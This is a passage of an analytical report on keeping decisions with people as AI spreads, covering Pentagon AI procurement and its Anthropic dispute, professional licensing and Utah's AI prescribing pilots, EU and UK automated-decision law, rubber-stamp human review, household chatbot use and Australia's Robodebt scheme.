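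Officials justify this by pointing to rivals. One told Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, that the department was deploying technology "faster than our adversaries can adapt". A January 2026 memo called for an "AI-first" force "from front to back", which extends the argument from combat to office work such as payroll, although adversaries gain little if an officer fills in his own travel form. The Pentagon also promoted the platform heavily. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) reports that the Pentagon made use mandatory, although a launch poster only "highly encouraged" it.

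People are still supposed to make decisions about force. A 2023 directive requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders "appropriate levels of human judgment", and in June 2026 Trump ordered an update to reflect advances in AI, as AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reported. The Pentagon had revised its guidance on choosing targets that April. Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* quotes a new chapter on future systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. According to the chapter, faster warfare and adversaries' AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

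The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself and that a person always takes part in critical decisions. The chapter doesn't contradict this, because it describes a possible future. But it suggests that the Pentagon would give up human control over targets if an enemy's systems became fast enough. If so, the current policy only delays handing those decisions to AI.

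The Pentagon office meant to promote responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress (Military Times, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, 2026). The auditors also surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). The sample was small, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

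### A clause that lasted seven months

A contract can also keep decisions with people. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a contract with Anthropic and accepted its usage policy, according to Mondaq's *Pentagon Designates Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The policy banned the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. It also set a minimum level of human involvement in targeting by banning the use of Claude in weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention.

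In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post based on the later court opinion. Anthropic refused to drop its two limits. Trump then issued his order against Claude, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk and gave its own offices up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The Pentagon argued that a private company shouldn't dictate how the military uses what it has bought. That objection is reasonable, but accepting it leaves the limits up to a buyer that may want to remove them.

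According to Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, Hegseth said that Anthropic would keep providing its services for up to six months to allow a "seamless transition" to another technology. Plans to add Claude to GenAI.mil collapsed, and the platform got ChatGPT and Grok instead. Civilian agencies cancelled or paused their use of Claude, so people may have taken back some of the work for a while. But the Pentagon planned to replace one company's AI with another's, and competition between suppliers made that easy.

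The courts have split over the ban. In August a judge in California ruled against the government, but her order left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). In September an appeals court in Washington, ruling under a different law, let the Pentagon continue removing Claude (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). By late October, GSA was offering Claude to government customers at the new discount (ExecutiveGov, *GSA, Anthropic Expand OneGov Claude Agreement*, 2026).

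### Floors that the buyer sets

Agencies can reduce their dependence on any one supplier by running their own platform. GSA's USAi, launched in August 2025, lets federal staff test models from several companies, and GSA was able to remove Claude in February without shutting down the rest. Such a platform makes it easier to change suppliers but no easier to do without AI. A government that trained and ran its own model would also avoid suppliers' price rises and unwanted updates, but it might delegate more to AI because ministers would have full control over the system.

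A clause in the government's own contracts has an advantage over a supplier's usage policy because every bidder has to accept it. If the ministry required a person to read each disability file and make the assessment, the company with 30 assessors would have to hire more, and neither company could win by removing people from the assessments. M-25-22 already requires contracts for high-impact AI to meet the government's rules on human oversight and appeals, but it doesn't apply to AI bought as part of a national security system, where rivalry is strongest.

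The ban on Claude suggests that such a clause could be enforceable, since the Pentagon expected contractors to certify that they weren't using it, but proving that an assessor has read a file is harder. The company would also have a reason to ask for a looser clause when the contract came up for renewal, and could offer the ministry a lower price in return.

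## Licences and laws that reserve decisions for people

Licensing laws and general rules on automated decisions cover everyone in a field, while a contract clause covers one supplier until the contract ends. The laws and rules therefore seem a better way to guarantee a lasting minimum of human decision-making, but many of them require only a person's signature, and people can sign work they haven't done.

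### One signature for ten times the cases

A medical licence requirement can keep out an AI company that employs no doctors, but doctors still compete with one another, and a licence rarely limits how many cases a doctor may take on.

Suppose patients in one region request 4,800 prescription renewals a day and doctors earn $120 an hour. A doctor needs ten minutes to handle a request herself, but only one minute if an AI system questions the patient, checks the record and drafts the decision.

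| | Ten minutes each | One minute each |
|---|---|---|
| Renewals per doctor in an eight-hour day | 48 | 480 |
| Doctors needed | 100 | 10 |
| Cost of the doctor's time per renewal | $20 | $2 |

A doctor has signed every renewal in both columns, so nobody has broken the law. But ninety doctors have lost this part of their work, and the other ten mostly approve what the system drafts. Doctronic charges $4 for each prescription it renews with AI in Utah, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. At that price, a clinic that still spends ten minutes on each renewal would lose $16 on each one, so it would struggle to survive on this work.

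The licence still has some value for the ten doctors, but it protects their income more than their judgement. An AI company that needs a doctor's name has to pay for one.

### Illinois reserves the conversation

Illinois's *Public Act 104-0054*, passed in 2025, requires licensed therapists to do more than sign off on AI's work. They may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but they need the client's written consent if it records or transcribes a session. They may not let AI make therapeutic decisions on its own, detect emotions, or communicate therapeutically with clients, which includes offering reassurance. AI may draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it.

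The rule on treatment plans could easily become a formality, since a therapist can approve ten plans in the time she used to spend writing one. The ban on AI conversation with clients is much harder to get around, because the therapist has to be there for the whole session and the client would notice if she weren't. Of the licensing rules discussed here, this one comes closest to guaranteeing a minimum of human work.

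The Illinois law has been in force since August 2025 and carries fines of up to $10,000 per violation. IDFPR (2025), the state's licensing department, reported that the bill passed unanimously, and the social workers' association welcomed it.

However, the Act exempts self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy. It stops therapists from delegating, but it can't do much about clients who take their troubles to a general chatbot. Those cases fall to other kinds of law. Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes five lawsuits, settled in January 2026, over chatbots and teenagers' suicides or mental health crises. In May, Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine filed a complaint that the firm calls the first of its kind.

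### England licenses AI law firms

In spring 2025, the SRA, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law, a law firm that provides its services through an AI system. The firm helps businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims court. Named solicitors are accountable for everything the system produces, and the client approves each step. The system may not propose case law, an area where language models often invent material.

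Garfield charges £2 for a polite reminder, £7.50 for a formal letter before action and £50 for a claim form with its particulars, according to Law360's *SRA OKs 1st AI Law Firm*. A solicitor who charges £200 an hour would have to write the formal letter in just over two minutes to match Garfield's price. Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* reports that other law firms can offer the service under their own brand, so a solicitor can also respond to Garfield by using it.

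In February 2026, the SRA authorised a second AI firm, LawFairy, which works on immigration cases and flags questions of credibility or proportionality for a person. Thomas (2026) reports in *Future of law* that no other jurisdiction had copied the SRA's approach by April. One lawyer she interviewed doubted that complaints procedures could handle cases in which no individual lawyer had exercised judgement.

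At Garfield, a lawyer checks documents written by a language model before they go out. The firm's co-founder Philip Young told Thomas that lawyers rarely change anything, so "the human-in-the-loop might be more a risk factor than a benefit". He may be right about reminders for unpaid invoices, but he also has a commercial reason to think so, because at £7.50 a letter even a short check uses up much of the fee. The SRA planned closer oversight for the launch phase, which suggests it expected to relax that oversight later.

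### Utah lets the review shrink

Utah still has its rule that only licensed people may prescribe, but a 2024 law lets the state stop enforcing rules against a named company for up to a year, with up to two extensions. Doctronic got such an agreement for AI prescription renewals and began around the turn of 2026. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) notes that federal law doesn't technically allow such renewals either, but that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled it won't intervene.

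Doctronic's system may renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions, but it may not start new treatments or handle controlled substances. In the first phase, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, a doctor reviews it soon afterwards, and in the third, doctors check only random samples. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets either side end the arrangement at any time.

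The state that issues a professional licence can also waive it, even when members of the profession object. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact, and 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. State officials refused, answering in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that doctors were still reviewing every decision and that the board's role is advisory.

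TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the first five months, doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended and wanted more information on the rest. They thought 31% of the cases it passed to a doctor didn't need one. An earlier update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits yet.

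The state has since tightened the pilot slightly by removing two drugs and requiring 250 reviewed prescriptions for each group of medicines before that group can advance. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Doctronic's first term ends in October 2026, and any continuation needs a new decision.

Meanwhile Utah has approved other pilots:

| Company | What its AI may do | Review at the start | Review later |
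|---|---|---|---|
| Legion Health | Refill psychiatric medicines | A doctor approves each of the first 250 | Monthly random samples |
| August AI | Refill medicines for stable adults | A prescriber approves each refill | After the fact |
| Expect Fitness | Plan pelvic floor exercises | A physical therapist reviews each plan | Lighter, if regulators agree in writing |
| Nolla Health | Assess acne and issue first prescriptions | Two doctors approve each prescription | At least 10% a month |

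The last three pilots date from October 2026. Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, describes them as a test of whether AI can expand access without replacing medical judgement. Nolla's pilot goes furthest in replacing that judgement, because no doctor has seen the patient before. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that each prescription still carries a clinician's name, though Nolla's chief executive acknowledges that no person writes it. The medical board did gain some influence over this pilot. Nolla met with it before the launch, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

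Reading one prescription in ten for ten minutes takes a doctor as much time as glancing at all ten for a minute each. Sampling is more honest, because nobody pretends that a person decided the other nine. But it misses many individual mistakes, which may be acceptable for acne cream. If Nolla issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and ten are wrong, a 10% sample has about a 35% chance of containing none of them (0.9^10).

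Nolla's system can reach the later stages only if it agrees with the reviewing doctors at least 95% of the time and misses no case that it should have passed on, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). The Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement from Legion, then more than 99%. But if reviewers get bored and approve everything, agreement rises to 100% and the system qualifies for less review.

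In the slides for the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, officials told the medical board that doctors agreed with Doctronic's system about as often as they agreed with each other. Comparing these two rates is a useful check on whether doctors are reading the renewals they review. If two careful doctors disagree about one renewal in twenty, but a doctor disagrees with the system about only one in a hundred, she has probably stopped reading them.

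The same slides include a request for help with about 40 new proposals and a list of ways to regulate AI in the long run. One option on the list is to give the AI itself a physician's licence, with a "digital residency", in which case the licence would no longer reserve anything for people.

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would remove the federal obstacle to AI prescribing by letting an AI system count as a prescriber if the state authorises it and the FDA has approved or cleared it. The bill was introduced in January 2025 and went to committee. It had not become law by July 2026, when the Associated Press reported that federal law still did not allow AI to prescribe, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027.

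### Liability now, and after AI becomes normal

Utah's agreements leave patients free to sue, and the companies must buy malpractice insurance or cover the risk themselves. Whether this deters delegation depends on how often the system causes harm. Suppose a harmful renewal costs $500,000 on average. If one renewal in 10,000 does harm, the insurer needs $50 per renewal, which would make a $4 service unviable. If one in a million does, it needs only 50 cents. Liability therefore discourages the use of dangerous systems much more than safe ones, as it should, but it does little to keep decisions with people when a system is safe.

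The law can also push professionals towards delegating to AI. A doctor is negligent if she falls below the standard of care, which is roughly what a competent colleague would have done. Once most doctors use AI to read scans, one who works without it and misses a tumour will have to explain why she didn't use it.

Courts sometimes expect a profession to use a new technology before most of its members have adopted it. In 1928 two American tugs lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. They had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, and few other tugs did either. The appeals court still held the owners responsible, and Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole calling "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". American courts usually let doctors set their own standard through custom, so medicine should change later than the tug case implies. Payment for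 using software may speed up that change. In July 2026 Medicare proposed its first separate payment category for clinical software, including algorithms that interpret heart tracings.

Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau argued in 2019 that malpractice law would eventually require machine diagnosis where machines outperform doctors, and that hospitals would then see little reason to pay for a doctor as well. They wanted the law changed to keep doctors involved.

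Juries may punish professionals for disagreeing with AI. In an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues (2025), American adults judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had worked without AI, compared with 73% when an AI system had spotted the bleed and 50% when the system had also missed it. The participants were volunteers reading a short description, not real jurors. Still, a radiologist who knows about such results has a good reason to agree with the system when she is unsure.

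### What licences cost and whether they raise quality

Voters and legislators will have to keep defending licences if AI makes the unlicensed alternative much cheaper. Research on licensing offers mixed support for keeping them.

Kleiner and Soltas (2023) compared occupations that some American states license and others don't. Licensing raised wages and reduced employment. Customers were willing to pay more for licensed work, which offset about 80% of the higher prices, so they ended up slightly worse off. Kleiner, Marier and colleagues (2016) studied states that restrict what nurse practitioners may do without a doctor. A child's check-up cost 3 to 16% more in those states, and the restrictions had no detectable effect on infant mortality or malpractice premiums. Farronato and colleagues studied an online marketplace for home repairs and found that customers cared about reviews and prices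 but hardly at all about licences. Stricter licensing was associated with higher prices but not with more satisfied customers.

The best evidence in favour of licences comes from American states and cities that began licensing midwives in the early twentieth century. Anderson and colleagues (2020) estimated that licensing cut deaths among mothers by around 7%. Untrained midwives could be dangerous, and families couldn't easily identify them. Licensing seems to improve quality most where unlicensed practitioners are bad and customers can't tell.

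People have tolerated markups of 3 or 16% for decades, perhaps because they never noticed them. AI could make the price gap far larger. Nolla's app costs about $5 a month, plus around $50 if the patient needs a custom-mixed medicine, while a visit to a dermatologist costs $150 to $300. Nearly all patients would notice that difference, and if the app treats acne as well as the dermatologist does, licensing can't be defended on grounds of quality either.

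Public distrust of AI may keep licensing requirements in place for longer. Law360 cites a survey of more than 4,000 American and British consumers in which only 4% would trust AI alone with legal services. But such distrust tends to be strongest among people who haven't tried the thing they distrust, and it does very little to protect a rule that lets AI do the work as long as a lawyer signs it.

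### Laws that require a person in any sector

Since 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. A company is exempt if it needs the automated decision for a contract or has the person's explicit consent, but it must then let the person ask for human review. A government can also authorise automated decisions by law, with safeguards, so the article keeps people involved in a benefits office's decisions, for example, only until the legislature passes such a law.

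Courts have interpreted "solely" fairly strictly. The EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The same year, an appeal court in Amsterdam considered the case of Uber drivers who had lost their accounts after software flagged them for suspected fraud. It found that the decisions counted as automated because Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* likewise says the rule requires a reviewer with the authority to overrule the system and enough knowledge to weigh the data.

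Britain inherited Article 22 of the GDPR from the EU and loosened it with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows most automated decisions if the person can contest them and get a human to intervene. The Act keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. Those limits would cover disability claims, although ministers can still seek a law authorising automated decisions using such data.

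Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that a person can understand, override and stop them, and can avoid trusting them too much. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence and authority. High-risk uses include hiring, firing, credit scoring and public benefits. These duties may not apply to a system that only prepares a file for a person to assess, unless it profiles people.

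None of this applies yet. The EU amended the Act to move the duties for most of these uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and postponed those for AI built into regulated products until August 2028. The European Commission had argued that technical standards were not ready. That is a reasonable excuse for one delay, but employers and agencies will have had several years to build their routines before the duties apply.

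In 2026, California banned employers from firing people on an AI system's decision alone, after its governor had vetoed a broader bill in October 2025. The effect of such a ban depends on what a manager must do before the decision counts as hers. If she only has to open the system's report and click "agree", an employer can comply in a few seconds per dismissal.

### How often reviewers overrule the system

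A review that the law reserves for a professional may realistically take only seconds. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had picked out the claims, and the doctors signed the rejections in batches. Cigna disputed the account and said the process covered simple, low-cost tests. Even so, state rules called for a doctor's judgement, and the doctors had given little more than a signature.

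Staff in public offices can also come to accept nearly all of a program's decisions, even without a profit motive. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish privacy group. The group blamed lack of time and fear of having to justify a change. Poland abolished the system in 2019.

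In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. Stevenson (2018) found that they changed their decisions at first and then drifted back to their old habits. Unlike a clerk with a queue of people waiting, judges have secure jobs, high status and strong opinions about defendants, so a score doesn't easily displace their judgement.

Reviewers also do better when they know something the system doesn't. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied a child protection hotline in Pennsylvania where a fault had produced some wrong risk scores. The staff, who had taken the calls themselves, were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, although they couldn't see which scores were wrong. A doctor who sees only the AI's summary of a patient has much less information to check it against.

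Without such knowledge, expertise protects only partly. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. Very experienced radiologists classified about 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

Experts may also lose skill when they rely on AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) followed experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, and the mix of patients may have changed. But if the effect is real, a law that requires a doctor to be present won't preserve her ability to catch the system's mistakes unless she also does some of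 the work without it.

A law can limit how many cases each person handles instead of only requiring a signature. After American newspapers reported in the 1980s that overworked laboratory staff were missing cervical cancers, the federal government limited each person to screening 100 slides a day. A cap can't make anyone pay attention, but it removes most of the gain from inattention. If doctors could sign at most 60 renewals a day, the 4,800 requests would need 80 doctors instead of ten, and each renewal would cost $16 in doctors' time instead of $2. Clinics would then have a strong reason to ask for an exception for cases that AI has already checked. The limit on slides already has a similar exception. If a machine has selected the parts of a slide that a person needs to look at, that slide can count as half a slide.

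## Time-use and usage data on households

Households have no competitors that can put them out of business, but more than half of working-age Americans now use generative AI outside work. They seem to use it mostly for information and advice, and very few say they use it for companionship.

### How many people use AI at home

Allen puts the share of Americans who used generative AI outside work at about 50% in November 2025, up ten points from a year earlier, based on a quarterly survey of people aged 18 to 64. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work* puts the share at 54.8% in the second quarter of 2026, up from 36% in the third quarter of 2024. Most of these people are regular users, since the companion series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Use Last Week Outside of Work*, puts use in the previous week at 47.9%.

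Estimates of personal AI use vary by survey. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI?* put it at 57% in June 2025, compared with 46% in Bick and colleagues' survey. About three-quarters of the personal users in the Brookings survey used AI to search or browse the web, so the gap may reflect whether respondents count a search engine as AI.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI staff and academic economists, used a language model to sort about 1.1 million ChatGPT messages without anyone reading them. Between June 2024 and June 2025, daily messages unrelated to work grew eightfold, to 1.9 billion, while work messages grew a little over threefold. By the end, 73% of messages were unrelated to work. If competition between firms were the main reason to use AI, we might expect work use to grow faster than personal use. But the study leaves out accounts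 that employers buy, so it misses some of the growth at work.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study with the same title, distinguishes personal conversations from coursework. Personal conversations made up 55 to 64% of the total in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. In India, work accounted for another 18.5%, leaving a fifth for coursework.

### Help with a chore and handing over a choice

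A mother who asks a chatbot to make her letter to the school sound more polite gets help with a chore but still decides what to ask for. If she asks the chatbot which school would suit her son and applies there without looking at any others, she has delegated the choice.

Chatterji and colleagues sort messages by what the user wants. In 40% of messages, which they call "doing", the user wants ChatGPT to produce something, such as an email. In 49%, "asking", the user wants information or advice, and the remaining 11% only express something. At work, 56% of messages are "doing". If 27% of all messages concern work, the share of "doing" outside work is about

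(40 − 0.27 × 56) / 0.73 = 34%

This is rough because the percentages cover slightly different periods. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that "asking" is still the largest category outside work and that "doing" is more than twice as common at work.

This makes households look more cautious than offices. However, the mother's letter counts as "doing" and her question about schools counts as "asking", so these categories can't distinguish chores from decisions.

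Usage data on health advice also doesn't show whether people are delegating decisions. In February 2026, 20% of American adults said they used chatbots for medical advice, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) lists diagnoses, lab results and treatments among the reasons, and nearly all of these users found the information helpful. Someone who looks up a lab result before seeing her doctor and someone who cancels the appointment because a chatbot's answer reassured her would probably both call the answer helpful, but the first is probably better informed for her visit, while the second has delegated a decision that no doctor will review.

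The evidence on schoolwork is slightly better. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) found that just over half of American teenagers had used chatbots for help with it. According to CSBA's *A top reason teens are using AI chatbots is homework help*, 10% do all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, 21% do some, 23% do a little and 45% do none. The 10% must include some pupils who have stopped doing the work, but also some who do every exercise themselves and ask for explanations. Parents haven't necessarily agreed to this, and *More than half of teens are using AI for schoolwork* (Angelo, 2026) reports that many don't know about it.

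There is much less information about childcare. Neither Pew's list of chatbot uses nor Chatterji and colleagues' list of topics has a category for it, so a question about a toddler's sleep would probably count as how-to advice or health. In one of the study's invented examples, a user asks for three cultural activities to do with teenagers. ChatGPT suggests a museum, which helps with planning, but the parent still has to take the teenagers there.

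AI probably does very little physical housework so far. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), based on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, found that only about one American in ten has a robot vacuum with AI features. Chatbots can take over planning and paperwork, which involve many of a family's choices.

### Competition between families

Families do compete, for instance for places at good schools. Suppose 60 children apply for 30 places and a maths test decides who gets in. One family buys an AI tutor, and its child rises ten ranks. The other families notice and buy the same tutor. If it helps every child equally, the same 30 children get in as without it, but no family can safely cancel, which puts the parents in much the same position as the insurers.

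Parents seem to have responded to this kind of competition before AI. The economists Garey and Valerie Ramey argued in *The Rug Rat Race* (2010) that competition for college places explains much of the rise in American parents' childcare time since the mid-1990s. College-educated mothers added about nine hours a week, roughly twice the increase among other mothers. The Rameys found no similar rise in Canada, where families compete less for university places.

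Competition probably doesn't fully explain why parents spend more time on childcare. Giulia Dotti Sani and Judith Treas (2016) compared eleven Western countries between 1965 and 2012 and found that parents' childcare time rose in all of them except France. Mothers' average nearly doubled, to 104 minutes a day. Competition for elite colleges is much weaker in some of these countries than in the United States, so ideas about what good parents do must have changed as well.

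The parents in the Rameys' account responded to competition by doing more themselves rather than delegating. Whether AI reverses this depends on how pupils competing for places are assessed. Pupils who let a chatbot do their homework are at a disadvantage in an exam taken without phones, but if teachers grade essays written at home, those who refuse to use one may lose marks to classmates who do. The figures on schoolwork don't show how many teenagers use chatbots because they're afraid of falling behind.

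The same reasoning applies to job applications and dating profiles, where people compete for an employer's or a partner's attention. But Pew's list of uses includes neither, so it provides no evidence that this competition makes people delegate.

### What happened to the time that appliances saved

Household appliances saved less time than their buyers might have expected. The sociologist Joann Vanek reported in 1974 that American women without paid jobs spent about 52 hours a week on housework in the 1920s and 55 in the 1960s, even though many had acquired washing machines and vacuum cleaners in between. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan explained in *More Work for Mother* (1983) that families with a washing machine washed their clothes more often and took back laundry they used to send out. Michael Bittman, James Rice and Judy Wajcman likewise found, using Australian data from the 1990s,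 that owning appliances rarely reduced the time women spent on housework.

Vanek's figures cover only women without jobs, so they understate the decline in women's housework. Valerie Ramey (2009) estimated that all working-age women averaged about 6 hours less housework a week in 1965 than in 1900, and another 12 hours less by 2005. Men did 13 hours more a week in 2005 than in 1900. Average time spent on housework across the whole population rose slightly during the century.

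AI could raise standards in the same way. If a chatbot can plan a birthday party in a minute, parents may hold more elaborate parties and spend the afternoon making what it suggested. A time diary would then show no saving, even though the parents had stopped doing the planning. Appliances are therefore a reasonable guide to how many hours AI will free, but a poor guide to who will make the decisions, because appliances such as washing machines took over physical work and left the decisions to people.

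### Working hours, outside expectations and convenience

Paid work limits what people do at home. In Vanek's data, women with jobs did about 26 hours of housework a week, less than half as much as women without jobs. A parent who gets home from work at seven has a reason to let a chatbot plan the week's meals.

AI at work might also give some of that time back. Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, estimate that it saved 2.16% of all working hours in the first quarter of 2026. In a 40-hour week, that is

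0.0216 × 40 × 60 = 52 minutes

or about seven minutes a day at home, if employers let people leave early. In the British office trials, staff mostly reported spending the time they saved on more work. The estimate doesn't show where the time goes, and it provides no evidence that people with long hours delegate more at home.

Schools, banks and public offices could also come to assume that everyone has an AI assistant. A school might send parents forty pages about a new curriculum because it expects a chatbot to summarise them. Kulveit and colleagues expect network effects of this kind in culture and social life, where avoiding AI becomes harder as more people use it. They compare the possible result to needing a lawyer to deal with the courts.

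Evidence that this has begun is hard to find. An office that made the assumption now would shut out many people, since Gottfried and colleagues found that about half of American adults, including roughly three-quarters of those 65 and over, never use chatbots. The closest parallel is probably web search. Search engines now place AI summaries above their results, so people looking for a web page get an AI's answer without having to decide whether they want one. Six in ten adults read these summaries. If only half use chatbots, then at least one adult in ten reads AI summaries without using a chatbot.

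Convenience is probably the strongest pressure on households, and it exists even without a rival or an institution. Non-work use of AI among working-age Americans rose by almost 19 percentage points in less than two years, though no employer required it. Chatterji and colleagues also found that people who had joined ChatGPT early sent more messages over time, and that a growing share of those messages were unrelated to work. They cite an estimate that Americans got at least $97 billion of benefit from generative AI in 2024 beyond what they paid for it. But usage figures can't cleanly separate convenience from the other pressures, because a parent who uses an AI tutor might be saving effort or trying to keep up with other families.

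### Companionship and what people refuse

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI will attract people because it can supply as much affection, patience and understanding as anyone wants, while most people can't easily get enough of these from each other. They expect this to encourage adoption even where talking to an AI is worse than talking to a person. They cite AI romantic partners and people who describe chatbots as close friends as early signs.

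So far, few adults say they use chatbots this way. The figures by age come from Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*:

| Use of chatbots | Under 30 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 27% | 25% | 17% | 11% |
| Emotional support or advice | 20% | 13% | 4% | 2% |
| Companionship | 7% | 6% | 2% | 1% |

Among all adults, 10% use chatbots for emotional support and 4% for companionship. Chatterji and colleagues classed 1.9% of ChatGPT messages as being about relationships and personal reflection, or about 50 million messages a day at June 2025 volume. Their sample leaves out users who gave their age as under 18 and people who use specialised companion apps. McClain and colleagues found that 12% of teenagers had got emotional support from chatbots.

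Talking to a chatbot also seems to do little for most people's loneliness. Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026) surveyed 496 Americans, 40% of whom had never interacted with a chatbot. Among the rest, three-quarters reported no change in loneliness, about 17% felt less lonely and 8% felt lonelier. Chatbots would presumably spread faster if they cured loneliness, though Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't require them to.

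Many Americans also disapprove. In June 2026, 39% thought chatbots did more to hurt than to help people who use them for loneliness, while 19% thought they did more to help, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support*. But disapproval may not keep people away. Pew Research Center's *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (2026) describes younger adults as largely pessimistic about this kind of support yet the most likely to use it, although the pessimists and the users may be different people.

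People who avoid chatbots altogether are harder to persuade. Gottfried and colleagues found that six in ten non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason. About seven in ten thought they were unlikely to start within a year, while 21% thought it at least somewhat likely. These answers seem believable, because ChatGPT use rose from 34% to 44% of adults in the previous year, so about 15% of those who hadn't been using it started. If network effects are as strong as Kulveit and colleagues expect, more people should eventually start than say they will.

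Counting the people who refuse to use chatbots doesn't show which tasks people want to keep doing themselves. A father who has AI write all his letters but insists on reading the bedtime story himself counts as a user. It would be more useful to ask people which tasks they would keep even if an AI did them equally well for free. Many parents would probably name the bedtime story, and few would name choosing car insurance. Yet a family that kept the bedtime story but let AI pick its insurer, bank and groceries would lose some of its influence over the economy.

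## Case reports: automated decisions in public agencies and workloads made by AI

Public agencies were letting computers decide who owed them money years before ChatGPT, even though no rival could take over their work. When such a system fails badly enough, judges and public inquiries publish internal emails about it, so we know more about why these agencies delegated than about why most offices or families do. The best-documented failure happened in Australia.

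### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran a debt recovery scheme known as Robodebt. Most of the benefits it covered depended on a person's income in each fortnight, so someone who worked for half the year and claimed for the other half might owe nothing. Robodebt took the income that an employer had reported to the tax office and spread it evenly over the period of employment, often given as the whole year. People whose declared income didn't match the result had to explain the difference online. If they didn't reply, the system treated the average as their real income.

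Suppose Mia earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then leaves her job to study. She claims a benefit for the other 13 and correctly declares no income. The tax office has A$26,000 on record for her, which gives an average of

26,000 / 26 = A$1,000

a fortnight. Say the benefit is A$500 and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$200. (These rates are invented.) The system concludes that she should have received A$400 less each time:

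13 × 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = A$5,200

With the scheme's 10% penalty, it bills her for A$5,720. She owes nothing.

Deanna Amato, whose lawsuit helped end the scheme, had also worked full-time for six months before becoming a student. Uneven income like hers was common. A report for the later inquiry, summarised on Austaxpolicy, found that only about 3 to 10% of recipients with earnings, depending on the benefit, had a stable income over the year. People who cooperated could still get a false debt. If Mia had logged on and correctly confirmed that she earned A$26,000 that year, the system would still have averaged it.

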